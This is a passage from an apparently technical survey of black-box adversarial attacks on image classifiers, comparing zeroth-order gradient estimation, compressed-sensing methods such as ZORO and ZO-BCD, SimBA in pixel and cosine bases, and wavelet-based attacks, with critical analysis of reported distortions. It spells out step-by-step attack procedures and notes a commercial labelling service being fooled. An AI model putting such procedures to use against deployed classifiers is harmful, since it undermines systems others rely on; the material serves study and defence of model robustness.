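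Gradient descent has the same bias. A step in the coefficients changes both $c_1$ and $c_2$ in proportion to the gradient at the first sample, so that sample moves twice as fast. In general, if $S$ is the matrix of the inverse transform, a gradient step in the coefficients moves the signal by $-\eta\, SS^\top\nabla f$ instead of $-\eta\,\nabla f$. For an orthonormal transform, $SS^\top$ is the identity. For the redundant transforms called tight frames, it is a constant multiple of the identity, which only rescales the step. Any other transform scales the step more in some directions than in others, which can help or hurt the attack depending on where the classifier is vulnerable.

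The continuous wavelet transform that Cai and colleagues use for audio is an extreme case. With 111 coefficients per sample, it leaves at least 1,760,000 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the sound. It also gives an attacker who can change only a limited number of coefficients far more waves to choose from, so a few of them are more likely to match the gradient closely. For a linear classifier, even a perfect match only reduces the distortion of the sound to $m/\|w\|_2$, the same minimum that a full search over the samples would find.

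## Estimating a sparse gradient from a limited number of queries

An attacker with white-box access can compute the whole gradient, sparse or not, with one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker gets only one loss value per query and must estimate the gradient from many such values. If a few entries hold most of the gradient's energy, the attacker may need far fewer queries, provided they can find those entries. The wavelet attack of Cai and colleagues depends on this possibility. It uses ZO-BCD, a zeroth-order optimisation algorithm, which minimises a function using only its values.

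### Finite differences along random directions

Let $f$ be the loss, $x$ the current input and $g$ the gradient of $f$ at $x$. The attacker picks a direction $u$ of length 1, queries the model a small distance $\mu$ away, and computes

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\approx u\cdot g.$$

This takes one query in addition to the value at $x$, which all directions share, and gives the component of $g$ along $u$. The curvature of $f$ distorts the result if the distance $\mu$ is too large, and Liu and colleagues warn that noise in the outputs can swamp the difference if $\mu$ is too small.

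Like the random subspaces of Fawzi and colleagues, $m$ perpendicular random directions capture on average a share $p=m/d$ of the gradient's energy, so a linear classifier needs about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum $L_2$ distortion. For a 299 × 299 colour image, with $d = 268{,}203$, this gives:

| Queries | Share of gradient energy | $L_2$ distortion, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07% | 36.6 |
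| 2,000 | 0.75% | 11.6 |
| 20,000 | 7.5% | 3.7 |
| 134,102 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 268,203 | 100% | 1 |

For a linear classifier, it makes no difference whether the attacker makes all 2,000 queries before the first step or spreads them over many steps, because the perturbation is still a combination of the directions tried. The estimated gradient is at an angle of about 85 degrees to the true one. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of squared error, which is of order $d/b$ times $\|g\|_2^2$ after averaging over $b$ random directions. Shrinking $\mu$ does not remove this error. With $d$ queries, the attacker can measure each coordinate separately and get a much more accurate estimate, but few attackers can make 268,203 queries for one step.

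An orthonormal wavelet transform leaves the share at $m/d$, because random directions in the coefficients are also random directions in the pixels. To increase the share, the attacker has to know something about the gradient.

### Finding a few large entries among many

Suppose the attacker knows that only one of eight gradient entries is non-zero, but not which one. They could test the entries one at a time, but they need fewer probes if they change all eight coordinates at once, each by $+\mu$ or $-\mu$. Say the non-zero entry is the sixth and equals 3. A probe with all plus signs gives 3. A probe with plus signs on the first four coordinates and minus signs on the rest gives −3, so the entry is in the second half. Two more probes each halve the remaining candidates, leaving only the sixth. This takes four probes instead of eight, and for 268,203 entries, 20 probes would be enough.

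Compressed sensing extends this idea to vectors with several non-zero entries. The attacker draws $m$ probes $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with random entries of $+1$ and $-1$, divides them by $\sqrt m$, and uses them as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The measurements, also divided by $\sqrt m$, form a vector $y \approx Zg$. With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the data, so the attacker looks for one with at most $s$ non-zero entries.

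If $Z$ roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, normally only one $s$-sparse gradient fits the measurements. Two different $s$-sparse gradients with the same measurements would differ by a vector with at most $2s$ non-zero entries, and $Z$ would map that vector to zero, which would not preserve its length. The formal version of length preservation is the restricted isometry property, which random signs provide with high probability once $m$ reaches a constant times $s\log(d/s)$. The number of queries then grows in proportion to $s$ but only logarithmically with $d$.

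### ZORO

Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) built an optimiser on this estimate in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*. At each step, ZORO queries the loss at $x+\mu z_i$ for every probe $z_i$, subtracts the loss at $x$, and divides by $\mu$. It then uses an existing algorithm, CoSaMP, to search for the $s$-sparse vector that best fits the measurements.

CoSaMP starts from an estimate of zero. In each round, it computes how strongly each coordinate correlates with the part of the measurements that the current estimate doesn't account for. It adds the $2s$ most strongly correlated coordinates to those already in the estimate, fits all of them by least squares, and keeps the $s$ values largest in magnitude. After enough rounds, ZORO moves $x$ against the resulting gradient estimate. It then applies a proximal step to account for a penalty. The attacker knows the penalty's formula,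 so this step needs no queries. If the penalty is on the number of changed entries, the step sets small changes to zero.

After $n$ rounds of CoSaMP, the estimate $\hat g$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\|\hat g-g\|_2\le(\psi+\rho^n)\|g\|_2+2\tau\sqrt{\sigma H}.$$

The term $\psi$ comes from the gradient entries outside the $s$ largest, and is zero if those entries are all zero. The term $\rho^n$ comes from stopping CoSaMP early. In the last term, $\sigma$ bounds the noise in the outputs and $H$ bounds the curvature of the loss. The constant $\tau$ is about 10. The bound assumes the best choice of $\mu$, $2\sqrt{\sigma/H}$.

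ZORO's theory also covers gradients that are compressible rather than sparse, meaning that the $i$-th largest entry is at most $i^{-\kappa}\|g\|_2$ for some $\kappa$ above 1. This condition is strong, because even with $\kappa$ barely above 1, the ten largest entries must hold at least 90% of the energy, however large $d$ is. The number of queries also depends heavily on $\kappa$. ZORO's convergence theorem for compressible gradients requires $\psi\le0.35$. With the published constants, this means $s$ must be at least 15 for $\kappa=2$ and roughly 900 for $\kappa=1.25$. For an input with 268,203 pixel values, and with the constant in front of $s\log(d/s)$ set to 1, each step then needs about 150 probes for $\kappa=2$ and 5,100 for $\kappa=1.25$.

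Plain random search doesn't automatically gain the same advantage. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi claimed in 2018 that it does, but the ZORO paper shows that their proof works only if the gradient's non-zero entries stay in the same places for every $x$. In the ZO-BCD paper's experiments on artificial functions with 20,000 variables and 200 non-zero gradient entries, random search needed about as many queries as ZORO and ZO-BCD when the positions stayed fixed, and many more when they moved.

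### ZO-BCD

ZORO's probe matrix has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, which makes it impractically large for a wavelet attack. With $d=676{,}353$ coefficients and $s$ equal to 5% of $d$, ZORO would need about 100,000 probes per step and nearly 70 billion random signs. Zeroth-order block coordinate descent (ZO-BCD) avoids this by estimating only a small part of the gradient at a time.

The attack searches for changes to the wavelet coefficients that lower the loss, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each changed coefficient. For images, Cai and colleagues used these steps and settings:

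1. Divide the coefficients at random into $J$ blocks of 170, which makes nearly 4,000 blocks.
2. Draw 52 probes, each with 170 random signs, and keep them for every block and every step.
3. Pick a block at random. For each probe, change the block's coefficients by $\pm0.01$, invert the transform, and query the classifier with the resulting image.
4. Run CoSaMP for up to 30 rounds to find a gradient estimate with at most ten non-zero entries.
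5. Move those coefficients against the estimate, with a step size of 10, and return to step 3.

An attack fails if the label hasn't changed after 10,000 queries. The 52 probes come from the formula $s_{\text{block}}\log(d/J)$, where $d/J$ is the block size and $s_{\text{block}}$, the number of non-zero entries allowed per block, is 10. The formula also gives 52 for the audio attack, which uses blocks of size 295 and allows nine non-zero entries in each.

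The published algorithm has no equivalent of ZORO's proximal step, and the listed settings include no value for $\lambda$, so it is unclear how the attack treats the penalty. The perturbations are still sparse, because each step changes at most ten coefficients.

The probe matrix now has only 52 × 170 = 8,840 signs, which greatly reduces computation. In general, each step takes time and memory of order $sd/J^2$, up to logarithms, compared with at least $sd\log d$ for ZORO. A variant with circulant probes reduces both to order $d/J$, again up to logarithms for the time. It draws one random row of 170 signs and makes each of the other rows by moving signs from the end of that row to the front. The attacker stores only the first row and a list of shifts, and can multiply by the matrix with a fast Fourier transform. The theorem for this variant requires more probes, a constant times $s_{\text{block}}\log^2(s_{\text{block}})\log^2(d/J)$.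 With the constant at 1, this is about 1,400 for the image settings, but a row of 170 signs has only 170 shifts, and the experiments used 52 probes.

Entries must be assigned to blocks at random because all the large ones might otherwise fall in one block. A random division puts about $s/J$ in each, and Cai and colleagues allow 10% extra. They prove that this is enough for every block with probability at least $1-2J\exp(-0.01\,s/(3J))$. For the image attack, with some 4,000 blocks and about 8.5 non-zero entries in each, this lower bound is about −7,700, so it guarantees nothing. If exactly 5% of the entries were non-zero, nearly a quarter of the blocks would contain more than the ten that CoSaMP may return.

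Tests on the artificial functions also favour few blocks. ZO-BCD reached the target on a quadratic function in 8 steps with two blocks and in 224 steps with 12. The total number of probes rose only about fourfold, because steps with smaller blocks use fewer probes. The entry for 16 blocks is "N/A". The paper recommends a "mild number of blocks", but an attack on hundreds of thousands of coefficients with only 52 probes per step requires thousands of blocks.

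### How much of the gradient random blocks reach

In theory, ZO-BCD needs the same total number of queries as ZORO, up to logarithmic factors, because each step uses about $1/J$ as many queries and the search takes about $J$ times as many steps. This assumes that the attacker can complete all those steps. With 2,000 queries at 52 per step, they can complete 38.

With periodized borders, the transform has 270,453 coefficients, or about 1,590 blocks. The 38 steps reach 2.4% of the blocks. A random block holds on average $1/J$ of the gradient's energy, so the attacker captures about 2.4% of that energy even if CoSaMP recovers each block perfectly. For a linear classifier, the resulting distortion is about 6.5 times the minimum (treating the transform as orthonormal), compared with 11.6 times for random directions. This is an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt{170/52}\approx1.8$. A sparser gradient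 would not increase this factor with these settings, because the blocks are chosen at random, regardless of where the large entries are.

Sparsity could help ZORO's own image attack more. That attack also worked on random parts of the input, but each part had 2,000 pixels, and the attack used 50 probes to look for ten large gradient entries. If ten entries held the gradient's energy, the distortion could fall by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2000/50}\approx6.3$ relative to random directions. Cai and colleagues expected gradients to be sparser in wavelets, but their wavelet settings assumed much less sparsity (10 entries in 170) than ZORO's pixel settings (10 in 2,000).

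An attacker can gain more from knowing which coefficients hold the gradient's energy than from knowing only that the energy is concentrated. In the white-box experiment of Guo and colleagues, the lowest-frequency 2,352 of 150,528 cosine coefficients seemed to hold about 40% of the gradient's energy. An attacker who spread 2,000 random perpendicular directions over those coefficients would capture about 34% of the energy, and fooling a linear classifier would take 1.7 times the minimum distortion. If the directions were spread over all 150,528 coefficients, the factor would be 8.7. The restricted attack requires a good guess about the frequencies, but not compressed sensing or a sparse gradient.

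Cai and colleagues also tried a guess of this sort, in a version of their attack that changes only the roughly 90,000 coefficients above 0.05 in magnitude. These coefficients make up 530 blocks, so 38 steps cover 7% of the blocks. Whether this reduces the distortion depends on how much of the gradient's energy lies in those coefficients, which the attacker can't determine from the image alone.

### Sparse signals and sparse gradients

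The clearest counterexample is a linear classifier, whose score $w\cdot x$ has gradient $w$ for every input. Photographs of a clear sky and of gravel have very different wavelet coefficients, but the classifier's gradient is the same for both. If the entries of $w$ look like random noise, they will look like noise in any orthonormal basis, so a wavelet transform makes them no sparser.

A neural network's gradient depends on the input, but in an orthonormal wavelet basis it is still the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. It is compressible if the pixel gradient, viewed as an image, has the smooth regions and isolated edges that wavelets represent well. Cai and colleagues based their expectation of sparser gradients on the input image instead. A network may well respond to the features that wavelets pick out in the input, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether it does.

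In the ZORO paper, Cai and colleagues computed pixel gradients at 100 random points in an attack on an ImageNet classifier, restricted them to a random 1,000-dimensional subspace, and sorted the entries by size. They took the decay of the sorted entries as a sign of compressibility, but any sorted list shows some decay. If the entries were pure Gaussian noise, the largest 10% would hold about 44% of the energy, and the largest 1% about 8%. The evidence for compressibility therefore depends on how fast the entries decay, and a sample of 1,000 dimensions gives little information about the few largest entries among hundreds of thousands.

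Even a very sparse pixel gradient wouldn't justify using wavelets, because they spread the energy of a single pixel over several coefficients. The long db45 filter spreads it much more widely than Haar, with a pixel far from the border affecting 45 × 45 = 2,025 coefficients in each first-level subband. A gradient can be compressible in both bases, for example if its large entries form a few smooth patches, but it becomes less compressible in wavelets as more of its energy is in isolated pixels.

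Researchers with white-box access can measure the gradient's sparsity directly. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto et al., 2024) computes gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients of images, audio and three-dimensional data in a single backward pass, and uses them to show which positions and scales influenced a classifier's decision. Sorting these gradient values by magnitude and summing the squares of the largest $s$ would show how much energy they hold, which could be compared with the same measurement for the pixel gradient.

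The ZO-BCD experiments indirectly test how sparse the gradient is. With 4,000 blocks, lowering the assumed number of non-zero entries from 5% to 1% of the coefficients raised the average $L_2$ distortion from 14.0 to 22.6. If 1% of the coefficients had held nearly all of the gradient's energy, the increase would probably have been smaller. But the lower setting also reduced the number of probes per step, which may have made the recovery less reliable.

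### The assumptions behind the guarantees

ZO-BCD's convergence theorem assumes that the loss is convex and that its gradient has at most $s$ non-zero entries at every point. Neither is true of the loss in an attack on a typical neural network. A convex loss would have no suboptimal local minima where a search could get stuck, and exact sparsity would mean that most coefficients have no first-order effect on the loss. Cai and colleagues would like to allow for approximately sparse gradients, but they leave this to future work because it is unclear whether random blocks of such a gradient would also be approximately sparse.

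The theorem for non-convex losses in ZORO's paper also assumes exact sparsity, and it guarantees only a point where the gradient is small, which need not be an adversarial example. The theory requires a convex penalty, but the number of changed coefficients is not convex. Both papers assume that the loss is twice differentiable, with limited curvature. Kasmi and colleagues point out, however, that a classifier's output is not continuously differentiable and that its gradients can fluctuate sharply at small scales. A finite difference then measures an average slope over the distance of the probe, which may differ from the gradient at the starting point.

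There are also too few probes for the recovery theorem to apply. To guarantee recovery of ten entries, the theorem requires $Z$ to preserve the squared length of every vector with up to 40 non-zero entries to within about 38%. With 52 random probes, those squared lengths can shrink to less than 2% of their original value or grow to 3.5 times it, according to a standard estimate from random matrix theory. Meeting the condition would take about 1,300 probes per block, but 170 are enough to measure every coefficient separately. CoSaMP can still work when the condition isn't met. Cai and colleagues say in the ZORO paper that the estimate is likely to point downhill even when the gradient isn't compressible. An attack can succeed by taking many steps based on such estimates, so its success is not evidence that the gradient was sparse.

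Qiu and Tong (2024), in *Gradient Compressed Sensing*, replace exact sparsity with a weaker condition that also applies to non-convex functions. They require only that the $s$ largest entries of the gradient hold at least a fixed share of its energy at every point. This share is the $p$ that determines the distortion for a linear classifier, so the assumption matches what an attacker needs to know.

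Their algorithm, GraCe, uses the answers to earlier queries to choose each new one. It first divides the coordinates into random groups, small enough that most contain no more than one large entry. Suppose a group has one non-zero entry. A probe that changes every coordinate by the same amount gives that entry's value, and a probe that changes the first coordinate by one unit, the second by two units and so on gives the value times its position. The second result divided by the first is the position. Smaller non-zero entries distort this ratio, so GraCe numbers whole subgroups instead of single coordinates, adds random signs, and narrows the search over several rounds. Finally, it measures the remaining candidate coordinates one by one.

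GraCe's queries per step grow as $s\log\log(d/s)$, compared with $s\log(d/s)$ for ZORO. In tests on functions with 10,000 variables, GraCe outperformed 12 other methods. But the proof that it can locate a large gradient entry requires that entry to be about 135 times the $L_2$ norm of the rest of its group. Qiu and Tong had already reduced this constant from 579,263. A gradient that resembles random noise has no entries that large relative to their groups, unless the groups are so small that the attacker saves little compared with measuring every coordinate.

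## Query-based attacks on image classifiers: pixels, cosines and wavelets compared

Measuring what a basis contributes to an attack requires changing only the basis and keeping the algorithm, classifier and step size fixed. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* by running a short algorithm called SimBA on pixels and then on cosines. Cai and colleagues changed several things at once in their wavelet experiment, so its lower distortion is harder to interpret.

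### SimBA in pixels and cosines

SimBA needs the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, but it does not estimate a gradient. The attacker chooses an orthonormal basis and a step size $\varepsilon$, then repeats these steps until the label changes:

1. Draw a direction $q$ at random from the basis, without replacement.
2. Add $\varepsilon q$ to the image and query the classifier. If the probability of the correct label falls, keep the change.
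3. If not, try $-\varepsilon q$ instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither works, discard the direction.

Each direction is one colour value of one pixel in the pixel basis, and a wave that covers the whole image in the cosine basis (SimBA-DCT).

All accepted steps have length $\varepsilon$ and are perpendicular to each other. After $T$ accepted steps, Pythagoras' theorem therefore gives

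$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon^2=T\varepsilon^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt T.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, 100 accepted steps produce an $L_2$ distortion of 2, and 400 steps produce 4. The basis doesn't appear in this formula, so it can affect the distortion only by changing the number of accepted steps.

A linear classifier shows how large that effect is. Let $m$ again be the margin, and let $a$ be the average amount by which the margin shrinks per unit of distance along the accepted directions. The attacker needs $T=m/(\varepsilon a)$ steps, and the distortion is

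$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon m}{a}}.$$

If the directions are twice as steep, the attack needs half as many steps and the distortion falls by a factor of 1.41. Halving the step size $\varepsilon$ reduces the distortion by the same factor but doubles the number of steps. Two bases can therefore be compared fairly only at the same step size, and Guo and colleagues used 0.2 for both.

They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and then a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10:

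| Test | Basis | Success | Mean queries | Mean $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Cosines | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Pixels | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Cosines | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Pixels | 100% | 322 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Cosines | 100% | 353 | 2.21 |

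In the untargeted ImageNet test, using cosines instead of pixels lowered both the distortion and the number of queries by about 23%. By the $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ rule, a distortion of 3.98 corresponds to about 396 accepted steps and 3.06 to about 234, so the attack needed about 1.7 times as many steps with pixels as with cosines. These estimates are rough because the table gives averages over many images. Guo and colleagues also sampled directions at random and found that 98% of the cosines lowered the correct label's probability with one sign or the other, compared with 73% of the pixels.

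In the targeted test, cosines again gave less distortion but needed more queries on average than pixels. The median was lower for cosines, however, at 4,854 queries compared with 7,038 for pixels. Most images were easier to attack with cosines, but a few were much harder, and for some the attack had not produced the target label after 60,000 queries.

However, the two versions differ in more than the basis. SimBA on pixels draws from all pixel values, while SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it runs out. The restriction to low frequencies probably matters more than the use of cosines. The average squared slope is the same in every orthonormal basis, but SimBA's progress depends on the average absolute slope, which, as with sign steps, is lower in a basis where the gradient is compressible. Random draws from all the cosines could therefore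 be worse than random pixels, though Guo and colleagues did not test this.

SimBA also moves the same distance along steep and shallow directions, so in effect it builds up a sign step one coordinate at a time.

On CIFAR-10, cosines performed slightly worse than pixels. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images, which have fewer dimensions for a restriction to remove. The result also fits the finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that the distance to the decision boundary varied less with frequency on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

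### A wavelet version of SimBA

Guo and colleagues expect SimBA to work with any orthonormal basis whose vectors are quick to generate, which includes the Haar basis. But the argument about average slopes applies to wavelets too. An attacker who draws from all wavelet coefficients with equal probability has no reason to expect steeper directions than in the pixel basis, and so has to favour some subbands to do better.

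*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses wavelet packets, which split the detail subbands as well as the approximation at each level. The attack picks a band, changes $n$ randomly chosen coefficients in it by $\varepsilon$, and keeps the change if the correct label's probability falls. It adjusts the chance of picking each band based on the results. Each step has length $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, so $T$ accepted steps give a distortion of $\varepsilon\sqrt{nT}$ if the transform is orthonormal. As in SimBA, larger steps reduce the number of queries but increase the distortion.

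The attack searches the lowest-frequency band and two bands that contain the finer parts of coarser ones. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images with gradient attacks and computed the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed coefficients in each band. They took low similarity as a sign of a large perturbation, but similarity also depends on how much of the image's energy the band holds. For example, a perturbation of length 1 that is perpendicular to the image's coefficients gives a similarity of 0.99995 if those coefficients have length 100, and 0.71 if they have length 1. Low similarity may therefore only mark bands where the image has little energy, and it doesn't show where the classifier is most sensitive.

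The attack is better evidence because it tests the bands on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 99% over three datasets and three networks, higher than for attacks that use a single frequency band. They argue for combining bands, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether wavelets cause less distortion than pixels or cosines.

They also propose to replace $L_2$ with an index that divides it by the number of changed pixel values, because a concentrated patch is easier to see than a diffuse perturbation of the same $L_2$ size. However, an attacker can lower this index without removing the visible change. Changing one value by 0.5 gives an index of 500, after scaling by 1,000. If the attacker also changes 99 other values by 0.001 each, the index falls to about 5.

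### ZO-BCD on ImageNet

Cai and colleagues tested their block-by-block sparse gradient attack, ZO-BCD, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. The attack was untargeted and used a three-level db45 transform, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table combines their results with a conversion of $L_2$ to the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

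| Attack | Searches in | Success | $L_2$ | RMS change | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | Pixels | 78% | 57.5 | 0.111 | 2,400 |
| ZO-SGD | Pixels | 78% | 37.9 | 0.073 | 1,590 |
| ZO-AdaMM | Pixels | 81% | 28.2 | 0.054 | 1,720 |
| ZORO | Pixels | 90% | 21.1 | 0.041 | 2,950 |
| ZO-BCD | Wavelets, symmetric borders | 92% | 14.1 | 0.027 | 2,131 |
| ZO-BCD, circulant probes | Wavelets, symmetric borders | 92% | 14.2 | 0.027 | 2,090 |
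| ZO-BCD, large coefficients only | Wavelets, symmetric borders | 96% | 13.7 | 0.026 | 1,662 |
| ZO-BCD | Wavelets, periodic borders | 95% | 21.0 | 0.041 | 1,677 |

ZO-SCD estimates the slope of one coordinate at a time, ZO-SGD averages over random directions, and ZO-AdaMM adds momentum and scales its steps similarly to Adam.

The conversion divides $L_2$ by $\sqrt{268{,}203}\approx518$ for a 299 × 299 colour image and assumes that pixel values span a range of width 1. The ZORO paper states a range of −0.5 to 0.5. The ZO-BCD paper doesn't state its range, but about two thirds of its test images' coefficients were below 0.05 in magnitude, which would be very unlikely if pixels ran from 0 to 255. On this assumption, the main wavelet attack changed a typical pixel value by about 7 of 255 brightness levels, and ZORO changed it by about 10.

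The four pixel rows seem to come from the earlier ZORO experiment rather than a new run. Cai and colleagues' ZORO paper reports the same success rates and distortions, and multiplying its iteration counts by the queries per iteration gives exactly the query counts above. That experiment used 100 photographs, so the standard error of ZORO's 90% success rate is about 3 percentage points, and the difference from ZO-BCD's 92% could easily be chance. The paper also gives the number of variables as 65,536, less than a quarter of 268,203. If its images were that small, ZORO's RMS change was 0.082, and the $L_2$ values in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

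It is also unclear when Cai and colleagues measured the distortion. Both papers report the "final" distortion but count queries only up to the first success. ZORO changes at most ten pixel values per step and first succeeded after 59 steps on average, so by then it should have changed at most 590 of the 268,203 values in a full-size image, or 0.22%. The ZORO paper reports 0.73%. This would fit an image with 65,536 values, or a search that continued to its limit of 200 steps on a full-size image. In the second case, ZORO's distortion and query count come from different points in the search.

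Restricting ZO-BCD to the large coefficients reduced the queries by 22% and hardly changed the distortion. It also raised the success rate from 92% to 96%, a clear difference with 1,000 images. Cai and colleagues also tried setting the small coefficients to zero before attacking the rest. This gave a success rate of 96% and an $L_2$ distortion of 13.1 with 1,546 queries, but they caution that the comparison isn't quite fair because the compression alters the image before the attack begins.

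### Why the distortion fell

The main ZO-BCD attack produced a third less distortion than ZORO. It used wavelets instead of pixels as the basis, but it also changed the block size, the assumed sparsity and the number of variables. Cai and colleagues report no run of ZO-BCD on image pixels, which would have isolated the effect of the basis. Two of their other experiments help narrow down the cause.

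In the first, they used 4,000 blocks and varied the share of gradient entries that the attack assumes to be non-zero:

| Assumed share | Success | $L_2$ | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 22.6 | 2,440 |
| 2.5% | 93% | 16.5 | 2,086 |
| 5% | 91% | 14.0 | 2,109 |
| 10% | 90% | 13.1 | 2,364 |

The distortion stayed between 13.8 and 15.3 when the number of blocks ranged from 2,000 to 12,000, but it changed by a factor of 1.7 with the assumed sparsity. Cai and colleagues describe the attack as robust to both settings, which is fair only for the number of blocks. In all four rows, the attack changes about one coefficient for every five queries, because the number of probes grows with the assumed number of non-zero entries. The settings with more probes per step presumably choose the coefficients better.

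ZORO's pixel attack looked for ten large entries among 2,000, or 0.5%. The closest wavelet setting, 1%, gave slightly more distortion and a slightly lower success rate. This comparison gives no sign that wavelets helped, though it isn't matched either, since the block sizes still differed.

The second experiment changed how the transform treats the edges of the image. The main attack used symmetric borders, which produce 676,353 coefficients for 268,203 pixel values. With periodic borders, the two numbers are nearly equal and the transform is close to orthonormal. With this change, the distortion rose from 14.1 to 21.0, almost the same as ZORO's 21.1.

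So with hardly any redundancy in the transform, the wavelet attack lost its advantage in distortion. It still used fewer queries than ZORO (1,677 compared with 2,950) and succeeded more often. Wavelets may partly explain this, but so may the smaller blocks and the different sparsity setting.

### How a redundant transform can lose energy

One possible explanation for the lower distortion with symmetric borders is that part of the perturbation disappears when the attacker inverts the transform, but nobody seems to have tested this.

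The db45 filters have 90 weights, so a wave at the third level spans 624 pixels, more than twice the side of the image. With symmetric borders, the transform keeps a coefficient for every wave that overlaps the image, even if most of that wave lies outside. The inverse transform adds up the waves and crops the result to the image. If only a fifth of a wave's energy falls inside, raising its coefficient by 1 changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of only $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. With periodic borders, a wave that leaves the image on one side wraps around to the other, so its energy stays in the image.

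For this transform, we can calculate the average loss. Let $S$ be the matrix of the inverse transform. Because it includes every overlapping wave, $SS^\top$ is the identity, and a change spread at random over the coefficients keeps on average

$$\frac{268{,}203}{676{,}353}\approx 40\%$$

of its energy in the image. The $L_2$ size falls by a factor of $\sqrt{0.40}\approx0.63$. Applied to the 21.0 of the periodic attack, this gives 13.2, close to the reported 14.1.

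This close match could easily be a coincidence. An exact gradient step would lose no energy in the inverse transform, because the gradient is zero along any combination of coefficient changes that leaves the image unchanged. Only errors in the estimated gradient can lose energy there. The explanation is plausible because ZO-BCD uses 52 probes to estimate 170 unknowns, so its estimates are likely to contain large errors. The inverse transform would then remove some of the noise from each step.

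But the extra coefficients also spread the same gradient energy over 2.5 times as many blocks. For a linear classifier, each step should then make only about 40% as much progress, so the attack should need about 2.5 times as many queries. The reported number of queries rose by only 27%, from 1,677 to 2,131. The loss of energy can therefore explain the size of the distortion but not the number of queries.

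Step size is another possible cause. Cai and colleagues used a step size of 10 with both kinds of border, but the same value may not suit both. As with SimBA, an attack with smaller steps usually needs more queries and ends with less distortion, as happened here. A run with periodic borders and smaller steps would show whether redundancy is necessary for the lower distortion. Measuring the $L_2$ size of the perturbation in both the coefficients and the pixels would test the loss of energy directly. The published code from Cai, Lou and colleagues runs the image attack in MATLAB with its Wavelet Toolbox, so both tests should need only small changes.

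### The "record low" distortion

Cai and colleagues call their lowest distortion, 13.7, a "record low", but they did not include SimBA among their baselines. Two years earlier, SimBA had reached 3.98 with pixel perturbations and 3.06 with cosine perturbations, both with higher success rates. Its pixel version averaged 1,665 queries, almost the same as the 1,662 used by Cai and colleagues' attack.

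The two experiments used different classifiers and image sizes. ResNet-50 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. The same RMS change on a 299 × 299 image gives an $L_2$ distortion 1.33 times as large, so 3.98 becomes about 5.3, which is still well under half of 13.7.

The classifier may matter more. Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA on Inception-v3 and found it noticeably harder to attack, with some images needing more than 10,000 queries. They report success rates for this test but not distortions, though the $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ rule gives an upper limit. With steps of 0.2 and at most 10,000 iterations, the distortion cannot exceed 20, which is below ZORO's average. It stays under 13.7 if SimBA accepts fewer than about 4,690 steps. SimBA could therefore well have less distortion than ZO-BCD on Inception-v3 too, but confirming this would require a direct comparison under the same query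 limit.

Two of the other attacks in Guo and colleagues' comparison had average distortions below 13.7 on ResNet-50. Bandits-TD and the QL attack, both untargeted attacks that estimate gradients from scores, averaged 5.00 and 8.27, but their success rates were lower, at 80.5% and 85.4%. The only Inception-v3 result in the comparison is for AutoZOOM, with a distortion of 26.74, but that attack was targeted, which is a harder task.

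### Later query-based attacks

Several later attacks also restrict the search to low frequencies. *Projection Probability Driven Black Box Attack* (2020) treats the perturbation as a sparse signal and searches for it through a matrix of low-frequency waves. On Inception-v3, the attack needed at least 11% fewer queries than the best earlier methods. Adding the same matrix to existing attacks on another network, VGG-16, reduced their queries by 9.6% and raised the success rate. These savings are smaller than the 23% that SimBA gained from cosines, though the baselines differed.

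The same attack fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, in 84% of cases. SimBA had earlier achieved a 70% success rate on 50 photographs after 5,000 calls each, with success defined as removing the service's top three labels. Those calls cost $7.50 per photograph at the price Guo and colleagues quote, $1.50 per 1,000 images.

*Decision Based Black Box Attack Specific to Large Size Images* (2022) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label, not its scores, and changes only the low-frequency component of the image's wavelet transform. In a one-level transform, this component contains a quarter of the coefficients. An untargeted label-only attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong, then reduces the distortion. Adding the initial noise only to the low-frequency component preserves the original details,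 so the attack starts closer to the original image.

A very successful later attack works directly on pixels. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note in *Square Attack* that SimBA is limited by its small steps and cannot undo a poor one, because all later steps are perpendicular to it. Their attack sets a distortion limit in advance and uses nearly all of it from the start. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original, and keeps the result if the loss falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. On ImageNet, this took 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous $L_\infty$ attack.

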